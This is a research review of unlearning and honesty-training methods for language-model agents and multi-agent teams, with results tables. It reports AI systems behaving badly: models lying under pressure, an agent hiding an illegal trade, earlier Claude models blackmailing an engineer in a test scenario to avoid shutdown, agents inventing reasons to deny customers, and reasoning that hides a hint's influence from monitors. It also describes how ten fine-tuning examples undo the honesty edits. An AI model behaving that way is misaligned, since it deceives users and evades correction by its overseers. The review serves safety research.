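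Part of the failure comes from the length of the answers, which ran to about 500 tokens, or word fragments. At the usual setting, NPO's training signal almost vanishes once each token is on average about 15% less likely than in the original model, and the models reached that point within the first 50 of 500 training steps. Tang and Khanna then measured the change per token, which makes the signal last longer. One such setting reduced QwQ's deception to 0.3%, but it made R1 write fluent text that never answered the question. None of the settings they tried worked on both models.

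The alternative is to specify the answer. Counterfactual distillation trains the model to reproduce, under pressure, what it said without pressure:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(t^H, y^H \mid x, c^+)\right], \qquad (t^H, y^H) \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, c^-)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c^+$ is the context that rewards lying, and $c^-$ is the neutral context. The original model $\pi_0$ produced the honest reasoning $t^H$ and the honest answer $y^H$ in $c^-$. The loss is smallest when the edited model behaves in $c^+$ exactly as the original did in $c^-$. Deception fell to 2.5% on R1 and 0.7% on QwQ.

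### Context blindness

The model wrote the honest reasoning without seeing any pressure, so the honest reasoning contains no mention of it. A model that learns to reproduce this reasoning under pressure also learns to reason as if its instructions weren't there. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness, and it affected much more than lying.

For example, in one test the models had to play a friend who is keeping a surprise party secret. After counterfactual distillation, both models usually dropped the role and often mentioned the party. Each kept 2 of 30 secrets, down from 27 or 28. QwQ's compliance with a system prompt that banned commas fell from 100% to 20%. Scores on school mathematics and MMLU barely changed, because those tests use no system prompt. A developer who checked only deception and general ability would therefore have missed the damage.

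*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a misleading hint. The standard form of this training uses the same recipe as counterfactual distillation. After it, models that still followed a hint mentioned it less often in their reasoning, so anyone monitoring the reasoning would be more likely to miss the hint's influence.

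Their remedy leaves the reasoning alone and rewards only how often the model follows the hint. If $p$ is that rate with the hint present and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate at which the model gives the same answer without it, each response earns

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gave the hinted answer and 0 if not. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without. A response that follows the hint then earns −0.21, and one that does not earns +0.14, whatever either says about the hint. This reduced hint-following on types of hint absent from training at least as well as the standard method did, and the models largely kept mentioning the hints. Imran and colleagues did not test secrets or other legitimate instructions, where Tang and Khanna found most of the damage.

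### Noting the pressure and declining it

Tang and Khanna's own method is pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT). It keeps the honest reasoning and answer as the target but puts a short acknowledgement $a(c^+)$ in front of the reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PACT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a(c^+) \oplus t^H,\, y^H \mid x, c^+)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

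The symbol $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. In the flattery cases, the acknowledgement states that the system prompt requires agreement and that the user has suggested an answer. Agreeing with something false would be dishonest, it continues, so the model will work out the question on its merits. The retain term trains the model on its own earlier responses to harmless system prompts (370 for QwQ and 336 for R1). These prompts set formatting rules, personas and secrets to keep.

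The table compares the methods on questions that none of them used in training. In the deception test, the prompt still includes the pressure.

| Model and method | Deceptive answers (%) | Secrets kept (of 30) | System instructions followed (%) | Reasoning mentions the user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, original | 50.4 | 28 | 82.4 | 91 |
| R1, NPO | 25.0 | 25 | 82.6 | 76 |
| R1, counterfactual distillation | 2.5 | 2 | 54.8 | 14 |
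| R1, PACT | 2.5 | 25 | 81.4 | 98 |
| QwQ, original | 66.6 | 27 | 94.2 | 100 |
| QwQ, NPO | 2.5 | 18 | 96.6 | 100 |
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 0.7 | 2 | 74.8 | 34 |
| QwQ, PACT | 1.0 | 28 | 93.6 | 99 |

PACT's models were also about as accurate under pressure as without it, at 49% on R1 and 73% on QwQ. The original models were 7% and 5% accurate under pressure. By comparison, adding an instruction never to affirm a false claim, without any training, cut deception to 18.3% on R1 and 7.6% on QwQ.

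Both halves of PACT, the acknowledgement and the retain term, matter. With only the acknowledgement, the models mentioned the pressure but kept just 6 and 9 secrets. They kept most secrets with only the retain term, but their reasoning usually ignored the user.

The models became less deferential. On questions they could not answer alone, their agreement with a user's correct suggestions fell from about 80% to between 25% and 30%, and their agreement with false suggestions fell from around half to 4% or less. This change is arguably sensible, because a model that cannot answer a question also cannot distinguish a good suggestion from a bad one, though some users will find it unhelpful.

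These results are strong, but the test was narrow. About nine in ten of the held-out questions used one flattery prompt, another language model judged the answers, and each row comes from a single training run. Tang and Khanna also didn't vary the size of the promised reward. The acknowledgement came from seven prepared sentences, so the models may partly have learned to recite it. It is also unclear how well it would help someone monitoring their reasoning.

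### Ten examples bring it back

Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive pairs undid most of PACT's effect. The share of answers that an automatic check flagged as lies rose from 2.9% to 59.3% on QwQ and from 6.8% to 78.6% on R1, which is above R1's original rate of 63.1%. Ten pairs from questions that no training run had used worked about as well, so an attacker doesn't need the exact examples the developer trained on.

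To distinguish relearning from new learning, Tang and Khanna gave the same ten pairs to the original models. On questions where the models had previously resisted the pressure, QwQ now lied in 44% of cases and R1 in 31%. The unlearned models returned to lying more readily than that, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the behavior rather than removed it. But the comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the questions where a model resisted are likely the ones where it is hardest to make it lie. A model that had never lied under pressure would be a better baseline.

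Unrelated or harmless training may threaten the unlearning of deception less than it did the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, where training on ten harmless passages restored most of what RMU had hidden. After counterfactual distillation, a hundred training steps on honest answers to related questions left deception at 2.2% on QwQ and 5.8% on R1. However, honest answers reinforce the edit, while further training that rewards lying would work against it.

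The lying probably returned so fast because the edit only shifted the activations in late layers, so the models could still detect the pressure. After counterfactual distillation, a simple classifier could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones with at least 93% accuracy. Tang and Khanna measured the shift along the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. At layer 56 of 64, the average for pressured prompts moved from +176 to −171 on QwQ and from +210 to −126 on R1.

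In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found something similar in two smaller models. Training weakened the mechanism that let misleading hints affect answers, but did not remove it. Before training, a few attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, passed these hints through to the answer. Resetting those heads after training corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

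Tang and Khanna tried to make the edit resist retraining. At each training step, they simulated 16 steps of retraining the model to lie, then adjusted the weights so that the attacked model would still answer honestly. When they added this to counterfactual distillation, retraining on ten deceptive pairs left the flagged rate at only 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on R1. Retraining on 25 pairs broke the defence on QwQ, and tripling the attack's learning rate broke it on both models.

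The hardening took ten times the computing power and made context blindness worse. The models' reasoning mentioned the user in no more than 7% of cases, and QwQ followed only 71% of system instructions. Tang and Khanna have not yet combined the hardening with PACT, whose retain term might limit this damage.

### When the pressure changes

A developer cannot list every situation that rewards lying, so unlearning has to work under pressures that the forget set left out. Tang and Khanna tested this on counterfactual distillation rather than PACT, reasoning that both train towards the same answers. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning.

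| Pressure | QwQ | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The training prompts, new questions | 66.6 → 0.7 | 50.4 → 2.5 |
| A user's wrong guess, with no instruction to agree | 8.8 → 0.0 | 16.9 → 3.9 |
| The training prompt, then two rounds of pushback | 76.6 → 3.0 | 53.8 → 10.2 |
| Personas with a reason to misstate a fact | 44.1 → 20.9 | 34.5 → 17.5 |
| Inside information in a trading simulation (illegal trades) | 26.0 → 10.5–23.5 | 9.5 → 0–5 |

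The second row shows that flattery also fell when the models weren't told to agree, so the edit did more than teach them to disobey that instruction in the flattery prompt. Training QwQ on 90 MASK pairs and no flattery examples also cut deception on the flattery-dominated test to 7.4%, so the training must have changed something more general than the response to one prompt.

The effect was weaker for personas, even though they made up 13% to 18% of the training pairs. The ranges for the trading simulation, which Tang and Khanna kept out of every forget set, cover several variants of the method, some of which barely changed QwQ's behaviour. The edit reduced illegal trading somewhat, but no variant reduced concealment, the deceptive part of the scenario, once an agent had made an illegal trade. R1 made few illegal trades, so there is little evidence about its concealment, but QwQ made more.

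Lying for gain can also be a different problem from lying on instruction. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first had to show, in a neutral check, that it knew what the customer was owed. It then handled the customer's claim with either a private business goal that favoured refusing or an explicit instruction to deny the claim and invent a reason. With a distrustful customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases under the business goal and 88% under the instruction. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53% and 86%, respectively.

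A forget set built from instructed lies could therefore miss much of the lying a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro does unprompted. The same paper reports that fine-tuning towards honesty reduced lying under the business goal, so developers can train against such lying directly. Tang and Khanna's edit did worst in their trading simulation, which is their only test of an agent that lies to advance its own task.

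Training can also fail when the pressure moves to a different part of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues trained models with every misleading hint before the question. When they moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced hint-following by less than a tenth. The method closest to counterfactual distillation made one model follow late hints more often than it had before training. Spreading the training hints over several positions fixed this, but on one model it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

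Tang and Khanna's larger models did better. Even when the demand for agreement moved from the system prompt to the user's message and was reworded, flagged lies fell from 23% to 10% on QwQ and from 65% to 10% on R1. The gap between the two studies could be due to model size or to answer format, since Gupta and colleagues had their models answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

### Scenarios and reasons

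Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic faced the same question of generalisation in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The obvious fix was to train on similar scenarios, called honeypots, in which the model has a strong goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. This is ordinary training towards good behaviour, not unlearning, but unlearning with a forget set also assumes that the effect of training on examples will extend to similar cases.

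Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation cut misbehaviour on the test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios this similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

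Kutasov and colleagues then tried a dataset that looked much less like the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a considered answer without taking any action. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the result from about 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the model it produced did best on the broader audit.

The advice format was not enough on its own. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the explained principles reduced the misbehaviour, which fits the honeypot result. The rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways, so this evidence does not completely isolate the effect of explaining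 the principles.

Variety also seems to matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce a particular failing, such as deception. The agents saw only their scores on three to five benchmarks. The leading methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark kept out of the search, and the ones chosen for further testing mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failing. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Tang and Khanna's flattery pairs all share one system prompt, a similar weakness.

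Neither Anthropic's method nor any of these automated searches was designed to show that the old behaviour was gone from the weights. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived later reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. They explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

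### Whether this removes a concept

Tang and Khanna's models keep the concept of lying, and they need it to avoid lying, much as a trader has to know what insider trading is to refuse a tip. PACT relies on the concept because its acknowledgement describes agreeing with a falsehood as dishonest.

The unlearning targets the model's habit of asserting what it believes is false whenever a context rewards doing so. It would count as concept-level unlearning if it removed the habit in every such context, including those absent from the forget set. The edit removed nearly all the flattery across various wordings and about half of the lying under personas. It did not stop the model from concealing an illegal trade, so it removed at most part of the habit.

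Concealment may be especially hard to unlearn because it can arise without any request in the prompt. The flattery prompt states that contradicting the user brings a penalty, and PACT trains the model to name such a demand before declining it. An agent that has just traded on a tip has a reason to hide having done so, but that reason comes from its own earlier action. To decline that pressure, the agent would first have to notice it without the prompt stating it. Developers could add pairs from such situations to the forget set, but only for the kinds of pressure they had thought of.

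Training on a reason not to deceive might generalize better than training on a list of situations, because the objection to telling a user something false applies equally to a false report to a manager. PACT trains on a reason, though only in a few fixed wordings, while counterfactual distillation, the method Tang and Khanna tested for transfer, doesn't include one. To test whether the reason helps, researchers could run both methods in the trading simulation and compare how often the agents hide their trades.

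## Recorded action sequences and team habits

Tang and Khanna mostly scored single answers, but an agent can also do harm through a sequence of actions that are each harmless alone. Shi and Wang, in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, imagine a household agent that learned from a poisoned trajectory to put an alarm clock on a desk. Partway through the task, the agent runs the microwave for an attacker's benefit. It still delivers the clock, so training rewards the whole sequence. The agent needs the microwave action to heat food, so the smallest thing the developer can usefully unlearn is the sequence.

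Shi and Wang tried to remove recorded action sequences from language-model agents. In *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove habits from teams of agents. Unlike the exams on hazardous knowledge, both experiments kept the task running after the edit, with success worth as much as before. But the agents could usually succeed without the forbidden behaviour.

### Making the forbidden sequence the worst option

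Shi and Wang's method, group-injected relative policy optimisation (GiRPO), builds on GRPO, which scores each attempt at a task against the average of a group. For every task in the forget set, the current policy makes several attempts. GiRPO then adds the forbidden sequence to the group, as if the agent had just produced it, and gives it a reward slightly below that of the worst real attempt:

$$r^f = \min_{l} r^l - \delta$$

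If the agent repeats the forbidden sequence itself, GiRPO discards that attempt, so the agent never receives the environment's reward for it.

Adding a fake attempt can distort the scores of the real ones. Suppose four real attempts succeed and earn 10 each, and the fake one, the forbidden sequence, gets 9.9. Ordinary GRPO would normalize all five rewards together, giving each real attempt an advantage of +0.5 and the forbidden sequence −2.0. The +0.5 is spurious because four equally good attempts carry no information about which is better, yet the update would reinforce all of them.

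GiRPO instead computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the real attempts only, so each of the four gets an advantage of 0, as it would have without the addition. But $\sigma$ is also 0 here, and dividing by it would make the forbidden sequence's advantage enormous. GiRPO therefore adds a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator and sets a floor of $-\lambda$:

$$\hat{A}^f = \max\left(\frac{r^f - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},\ -\lambda\right)$$

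With $\lambda = 0.1$, the forbidden sequence gets −0.1, a milder push than gradient ascent applies. Unlike gradient ascent, this update also rewards the agent's other attempts at the task whenever some do better than others.

### The cleaning tasks

Shi and Wang tested GiRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned to do household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation. In one test, the forget set covered all 650 tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, with one forbidden sequence for each. After the edit, the agent attempted every task five times. Shi and Wang counted exact repeats of the forbidden sequence and used GPT-4o-mini to score how similar the new strategy was to the old one.

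| Method | Cleaning tasks completed (%) | Exact repeats (%) | Judged similarity (%) | Other tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.5 | 33.9 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 |
| NPO | 1.2 | 0.5 | 13.6 | 85.6 |
| GRPO on the other tasks only | 92.2 | 23.4 | 83.0 | 90.6 |
| NPO plus GRPO on the other tasks | 82.5 | 12.2 | 67.4 | 89.0 |
| GiRPO | 88.4 | 1.4 | 60.5 | 88.5 |

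Gradient ascent and NPO stopped the agent from repeating the sequences by leaving it almost unable to clean anything. GiRPO nearly eliminated exact repeats and lowered task success by only three points.

Exact repetition is an unreliable measure, though. The unedited agent chooses its actions partly at random, so it repeated a given sequence only a third of the time. Training with plain GRPO on the other chores, without a forget set, cut repeats to 23.4%, so almost a third of GiRPO's improvement might come from further training of any kind.

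The results for heating and cooling tasks were similar. In another test, Shi and Wang spread 100 forbidden sequences across all six types of chore. Exact repeats fell from 19.0% to 6.7%, but judged similarity fell only from 75.4% to 70.4%. The same happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a larger model's exact repeats fell from 19.4% to 3.9% and its judged similarity from 86.5% to 79.5%. In these tests, the agent kept earning reward for the same general strategy on neighbouring tasks, which probably helped preserve that strategy.

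Shi and Wang also tried listing the forbidden sequence in the agent's system prompt without changing the weights. On the cleaning tasks, this reduced exact repeats only to 29.4%, and they rose back to 31.2% when a user told the agent to ignore the system prompt.

### A detour is enough

One pair of trajectories in the paper shows how little an agent has to change to pass the exact-match test. Before unlearning, the agent went to the dresser, took the alarm clock, went to the desk and put the clock down. After unlearning, it first went to a drawer, opened it and found nothing, then performed the same four actions in the same order. This counts as complete forgetting under exact match, but if one of the four actions had been the attacker's, the agent would still have taken it.

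A result in Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, helps to explain such small changes. They trained models on mathematics problems by only penalising wrong answers, and worked out where the lost probability goes. When training penalises an output $y$, the score of every other option $v$ rises in proportion to the probability the model already gives it:

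$$\Delta z_v \propto \pi_v\, \pi_y \qquad (v \neq y)$$

Suppose an agent starts at the dresser 70% of the time, at a drawer 25% and at the bed 5%. Penalising the dresser then raises the drawer's score five times as much as the bed's. GiRPO's loss differs somewhat, but it probably also tends to move the agent to the nearest variant of what it did before.

GiRPO also penalises every step of the forbidden sequence, including steps that any solution needs, such as carrying the object to a sink. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports a related problem in mathematics training, where GRPO made correct answers less likely on a substantial share of questions, partly because wrong answers can be nearly right. A similar effect might account for GiRPO's small loss of task success.

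The remaining 60.5% similarity is hard to interpret. An agent that has to clean an apple must find it, wash it and put it down, so any two successful runs will look alike. Shi and Wang do not report how the judge would score two deliberately different solutions, so we can't tell how much of the similarity comes from the task and how much from what the agent retained. Gradient ascent scored only 13.4%, but mostly because the agent no longer did the task.

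GiRPO removes most of the harm if it lies in one exact order of actions, but if it lies in a strategy that many sequences share, the agent keeps most of that strategy, so this is not concept-level unlearning. The microwave example falls between these two cases, and testing it would require counting how often the agent still runs the microwave. The experiment did not include such a step. Its forbidden sequences seem to have been the agent's own ordinary runs, since 595 of the 650 had succeeded, which matches the agent's success rate before the edit.

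### Sequences that had worked

After the edit, the agent still exactly repeated an average of 9 of the 595 sequences that had completed their task, and none of the 55 that had failed. Shi and Wang attribute this to earlier training, which had rewarded the successful sequences and embedded them deeply in the policy. If so, the most rewarded misbehaviour would also be the hardest to unlearn.

The explanation is plausible, but these numbers barely support it. Nine in 595 is 1.5%, and at that rate we would expect less than one repeat among 55 sequences. Failed runs are also likely to be long and aimless, so the unedited agent might rarely have repeated them either.

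After unlearning, the agent completed 92.9% of the tasks in which the forbidden action sequence had originally worked and 40% of those in which it had failed. Shi and Wang attribute the 40% to unlearning, which they say steered the agent away from a failed approach. But they had sorted the tasks by the outcome of a single run, and a second run often ends differently even without unlearning.

### A habit that any pair can perform

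Wu and colleagues studied small neural networks rather than language models. Each network controls one member of a team, and the team shares one reward. Such teams develop habits that belong to no single member. For example, robots that must share a narrow gap may learn to have one wait while another goes through.

Deleting records of the habit is a poor way to remove it. In *TrajDeleter*, Gong, Li and colleagues developed a method for removing the influence of chosen action sequences from agents trained on a fixed dataset. When Wu and colleagues applied this method to teams, the habit survived in all five of their benchmarks. If the developer deletes the runs in which the first robot waited for the second, the second robot can still wait for the first.

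They therefore write the forbidden habit as a pattern over roles:

$$\varphi_f = \Diamond\left[\exists\, i \neq j : \text{Block}(i, \text{door}) \wedge \Diamond_{\le k}\, \text{Pass}(j, \text{door})\right]$$

The diamond means "at some point", and $\Diamond_{\le k}$ means "within $k$ steps". The formula covers every case where one agent blocks a door and any other agent passes through it shortly afterwards. A small program called a monitor follows each run and records how much of the pattern has happened so far.

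This is closer to concept-level unlearning than a list of sequences is, because an agent that opens an empty drawer on the way to the door still matches the pattern. But the developer has to define the habit using events a program can recognise, and a team that waits $k + 1$ steps no longer fits the definition.

### How CARVE edits a team

Wu and colleagues' method, CARVE, has four stages. It first estimates which agents' decisions lead to the habit. One network predicts the team's future reward, $Q^J$, and another predicts the probability that the habit will occur, $Q^\varphi$. CARVE then replaces some agents' actions with other plausible ones and measures how $Q^\varphi$ changes.

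Suppose two robots approach a gap. The predicted probability of the habit is 0.9 with both robots' original actions, 0.2 if only one robot keeps its original action, and 0.1 if neither does. CARVE averages each robot's contribution over the two possible orders of restoring the actions. Restoring a robot's action first adds 0.1 and restoring it second adds 0.7, so each robot is responsible for 0.4. CARVE also calculates that the pair adds $0.9 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6$ beyond the robots' separate effects, so the habit comes mainly from the combination.

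The second stage chooses which weights to change. For each direction $u$ in weight space, CARVE compares the effect on the decisions behind the habit with the effect on behaviour the team should keep:

$$\frac{u^\top G_f\, u}{u^\top (F_r + \lambda_0 I)\, u}$$

$G_f$ measures how sensitive the forbidden decisions are to the weights, $F_r$ measures the same for the retained decisions, and $\lambda_0$ keeps the ratio stable. By default, CARVE keeps the eight directions with the highest ratios and edits about 12% of the weights. The ratio identifies weights that matter for the habit but not which way to move them, because it is the same for $u$ and $-u$.

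The third stage supplies the direction. CARVE builds a teacher, which starts from the team's original policy $\pi_0$ and shifts probability towards joint actions $\mathbf{a}$ that promise high reward without the habit:

$$\tilde{\mu}(\mathbf{a}) \propto \pi_0(\mathbf{a}) \exp\left(\beta\, Q^J(\mathbf{a}) - \kappa\, Q^\varphi(\mathbf{a})\right)$$

Each agent then learns to imitate its part of the teacher's behaviour, while a retain term keeps unrelated decisions close to the original policy. Wu and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 8$. If two joint actions are equally likely and equally valuable, but one leads to the habit 90% of the time and the other 10%, the teacher is about 600 times as likely to choose the second. An extra 6.4 in predicted reward for the first would cancel that difference. The teacher therefore penalises the habit, and a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty.

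Finally, CARVE audits the edited team with new starting positions, swapped roles and, where relevant, unfamiliar partners. If the habit still appears too often, it adds those runs to the training data and repeats the edit. The accepted changes become part of the weights, so the team runs without the monitor.

### Blocking an action or changing the policy

In the Passage task, robots must pass through a narrow gap in a two-dimensional simulator, and the forbidden habit is for one robot to wait while another takes priority. Wu and colleagues compared CARVE with a runtime block that replaces any action that is about to complete the habit. They measured the habit's worst-case rate, which is its frequency in the test condition where it occurred most often.

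*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on simulated robot arms that had to pick up objects without touching others nearby. The runtime block corrected movements that came too close to an obstacle. The alternative, FailBank, recorded the corrections without applying them, and later trained the policy on the useful ones and on successful actions that had needed no correction. This is ordinary training rather than unlearning, but like unlearning, it changes the policy instead of filtering its actions.

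| Measure | Unedited | Runtime block | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage: worst-case rate of the habit | 0.755 | 0.341 | 0.340 |
| Passage: team reward per episode | 47.5 | 29.6 | 158.2 |
| Robot arm: cost of unwanted contact | 47.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Robot arm: tasks completed (%) | 66.0 | 49.1 | 74.5 |

In both cases, the block reduced the unwanted behaviour about as much as the changed policy did, but the agents did worse at their task. The agent keeps proposing the same action, and the block keeps rejecting it. One of Cui and colleagues' tasks was to pick up an onion standing near some bottles. The block pushed the gripper away from the bottles, and so also from the onion, until time ran out. The success rate fell from 81.3% to 1.3% with the block, but was 82.7% with the retrained policy.

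The robot-arm comparison was slightly uneven because FailBank's corrections used exact object positions from the simulator, while the runtime block had to locate objects with a vision model. Some of the block's failures may have been perception errors.

The Passage result needs more caution. The edited team earned over three times as much reward as the original, so the original policy was far from the best available, and the habit may have been lowering its reward. Other kinds of further training also raised the reward. A simple penalty for the habit produced a reward of 128.1 and a worst-case rate of 0.373, so most of the advantage over the block is not specific to CARVE. Rewards in this task also vary a lot. When Wu and colleagues compared the edited team with its own teacher, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −8 to +231.

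A block reduces an agent's performance less if the agent trains with it in place. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that trained from the start with a filter that kept them from stepping into lava reached high reward early. They had no established habit to abandon. Adding a block to a trained agent and then continuing to train it might therefore recover some of the lost performance.

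### Five teams and two attacks

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on five benchmarks. The habits were attacking the same enemy together in the strategy game StarCraft, splitting kitchen work into cooking and delivering, following one dominant member of a flock, yielding to a partner in a warehouse aisle, and always collecting food with the same partner. The last two columns give the share of its original task performance that the team kept.

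| Benchmark | Worst-case rate, unedited | With block | With CARVE | Performance kept with block | Performance kept with CARVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.941 |
| Kitchen | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.542 |
| Flocking | 0.793 | 0.480 | 0.222 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Warehouse | 0.875 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Food collection | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.938 |

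On average, CARVE lowered the worst-case rate by 83.3%. A low rate is not enough by itself, because the blocked teams in the kitchen, the warehouse and the food task avoided the habit but earned nothing (the zeros in the block's columns). Four methods that fine-tuned the policy without CARVE's teacher, including the simple penalty, had the same result. Only CARVE removed the habit in these three tasks and kept most or about half of the performance.

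The paper's reported rates of zero are uncertain. Its food collection rates are all consistent with 24 test episodes, and seeing no cases in 24 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. In StarCraft, the edited team still used the forbidden tactic in half of the episodes in the worst condition.

Wu and colleagues then attacked the edited teams in three tasks from the two-dimensional simulator: Passage, Flocking and GiveWay. One attack swapped the robots' identities, and the other used starting conditions that were not used in the edit. In Passage, the rate of the habit barely changed, from 0.340 to 0.351 and 0.343. In Flocking, it rose from 0.222 to 0.290 and 0.280, still far below the unedited team's 0.797. CARVE was weakest in GiveWay, where one robot waits at a crossing while another crosses. It had reduced the rate there only from 0.502 to 0.313, and the attacks raised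 it to 0.351 and 0.360.

These attacks changed who performed the task and where it started, but they did not make the habit more profitable. They therefore test whether the edit generalises across situations, not whether it withstands a stronger incentive.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on any edit of this kind. If two situations look identical to every agent but require different joint actions, the team will respond to both in the same way, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever its weights. This matters when a rule depends on something the agents can't observe. For example, servers in a web service may be allowed to share one class of content but not another. If they can't tell the two apart, no edit can make them stop sharing only the second.

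### Another way to earn the reward

GiRPO and CARVE use very different techniques, but both leave the agents another way to succeed. GiRPO keeps rewarding the agent's own alternatives to the forbidden sequence. CARVE's teacher searches for joint actions that earn reward without the habit, and each agent then learns its part in those actions.

The clearest evidence that this matters comes from a variation on NPO in Shi and Wang's appendix. In the main test, NPO's retain set contained other chores, and the edited agent completed 1.2% of the cleaning tasks. When Shi and Wang replaced those chores with different ways of doing the same cleaning tasks, the agent completed 87.9% of them, with exact repeats at 12.0%. The forgetting loss was the same in both versions, so the collapse in the main test came largely from not giving the agent another way to do the cleaning. However, success on cooling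 tasks fell from 83.7% to 63.6% in the new version.

CARVE's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, give less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Averaged over the three simulator tasks, the full method lowered the worst-case rate by 0.392. Without the teacher, the reduction was 0.274, and the average reward fell from 54.2 to 33.5. The average reward mostly reflects Passage, where rewards are far larger than in the other two tasks, and it implies that the team still earned about twice its original reward there without the teacher. Choosing decisions at random instead of by their estimated responsibility weakened forgetting more, cutting the reduction to 0.162. Dropping the retain term left forgetting unchanged but reduced the share of performance kept from 99.9% to 64.5%.

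An alternative helps most when it earns about as much reward as the forbidden behaviour. In the household tasks, a detour through an empty drawer earns the same 10 points as the direct route. In the kitchen, the team apparently earned most of its reward by dividing the work, and its reward fell from 216 to 109 when it stopped doing so. The insider trader from the first section is more like the kitchen team, because holding the stock earns much less than buying it on the tip.

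Yang, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Selective Amnesia* that suppressing the reward for an action changes the environment, whereas unlearning should change only the policy. One of their tests uses a grid of nine squares, where an agent can go straight to the exit or first collect a token worth 2 points. When they removed only the agent's knowledge of whether it had the token, there was still one square from which a detour of two extra steps earned as much as the direct route. The direct route became the best from every square only when they also removed the token's reward. This small example shows that an agent can forget something about a reward and still have a reason to pursue it.

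GiRPO changes the reward for the forbidden sequence only during the edit. Afterwards, the agent returns to an environment that rewards the sequence as before. Neither Shi and Wang nor Wu and colleagues then trained the agents further on that original reward. Shi and Wang leave recovery through fine-tuning to future work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a team can relearn the habit if it remains the single best way to earn the reward, and they do not claim to have removed every trace of it from the weights.

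The household agent might be fairly safe under such training. If the forbidden sequence and its alternatives all earn a reward of 10, the rewards give GRPO no basis for favouring the old sequence. The kitchen team is less safe, because an occasional return to the old division of labour would earn more than anything it does now.

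## Agents that recover what was forgotten through tools and memory

Removing a fact from an agent's weights leaves the agent's tools and notes intact, so it can often recover the fact without any further change to its weights. If it has a search tool, it can look the fact up. If it can run code, it can calculate a result it no longer remembers, or try several approaches and keep the one that works. If it keeps notes, they may still contain the fact, along with summaries and plans based on it.

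Taking away an agent's tools would usually defeat the purpose of deploying it. Developers could instead train the model to lose the ability to use particular tools. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), describes a method called ToolDelete that does this. After one model unlearned a fifth of its tools, its score on tasks that needed those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the other tools stayed at about 73. This could work for a tool with only harmful uses, but unlearning how to use a search engine would make the agent worse at finding permitted facts as well as forbidden ones.

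### Searching for what the weights have lost

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unlearned knowledge a search tool restores. In its scenario, a company makes a model unlearn a subject before releasing it. A customer then builds the model into an agent with tools the company doesn't control. The subjects to forget were 100 famous people and the Harry Potter books. The agent could search the web and Wikipedia, open pages, and query a local database of biographies or book passages.

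For the famous people, the score was roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appeared, in order, in the agent's response. When Qwen-3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered without tools, NPO lowered its score from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, higher than the original model scored without them.

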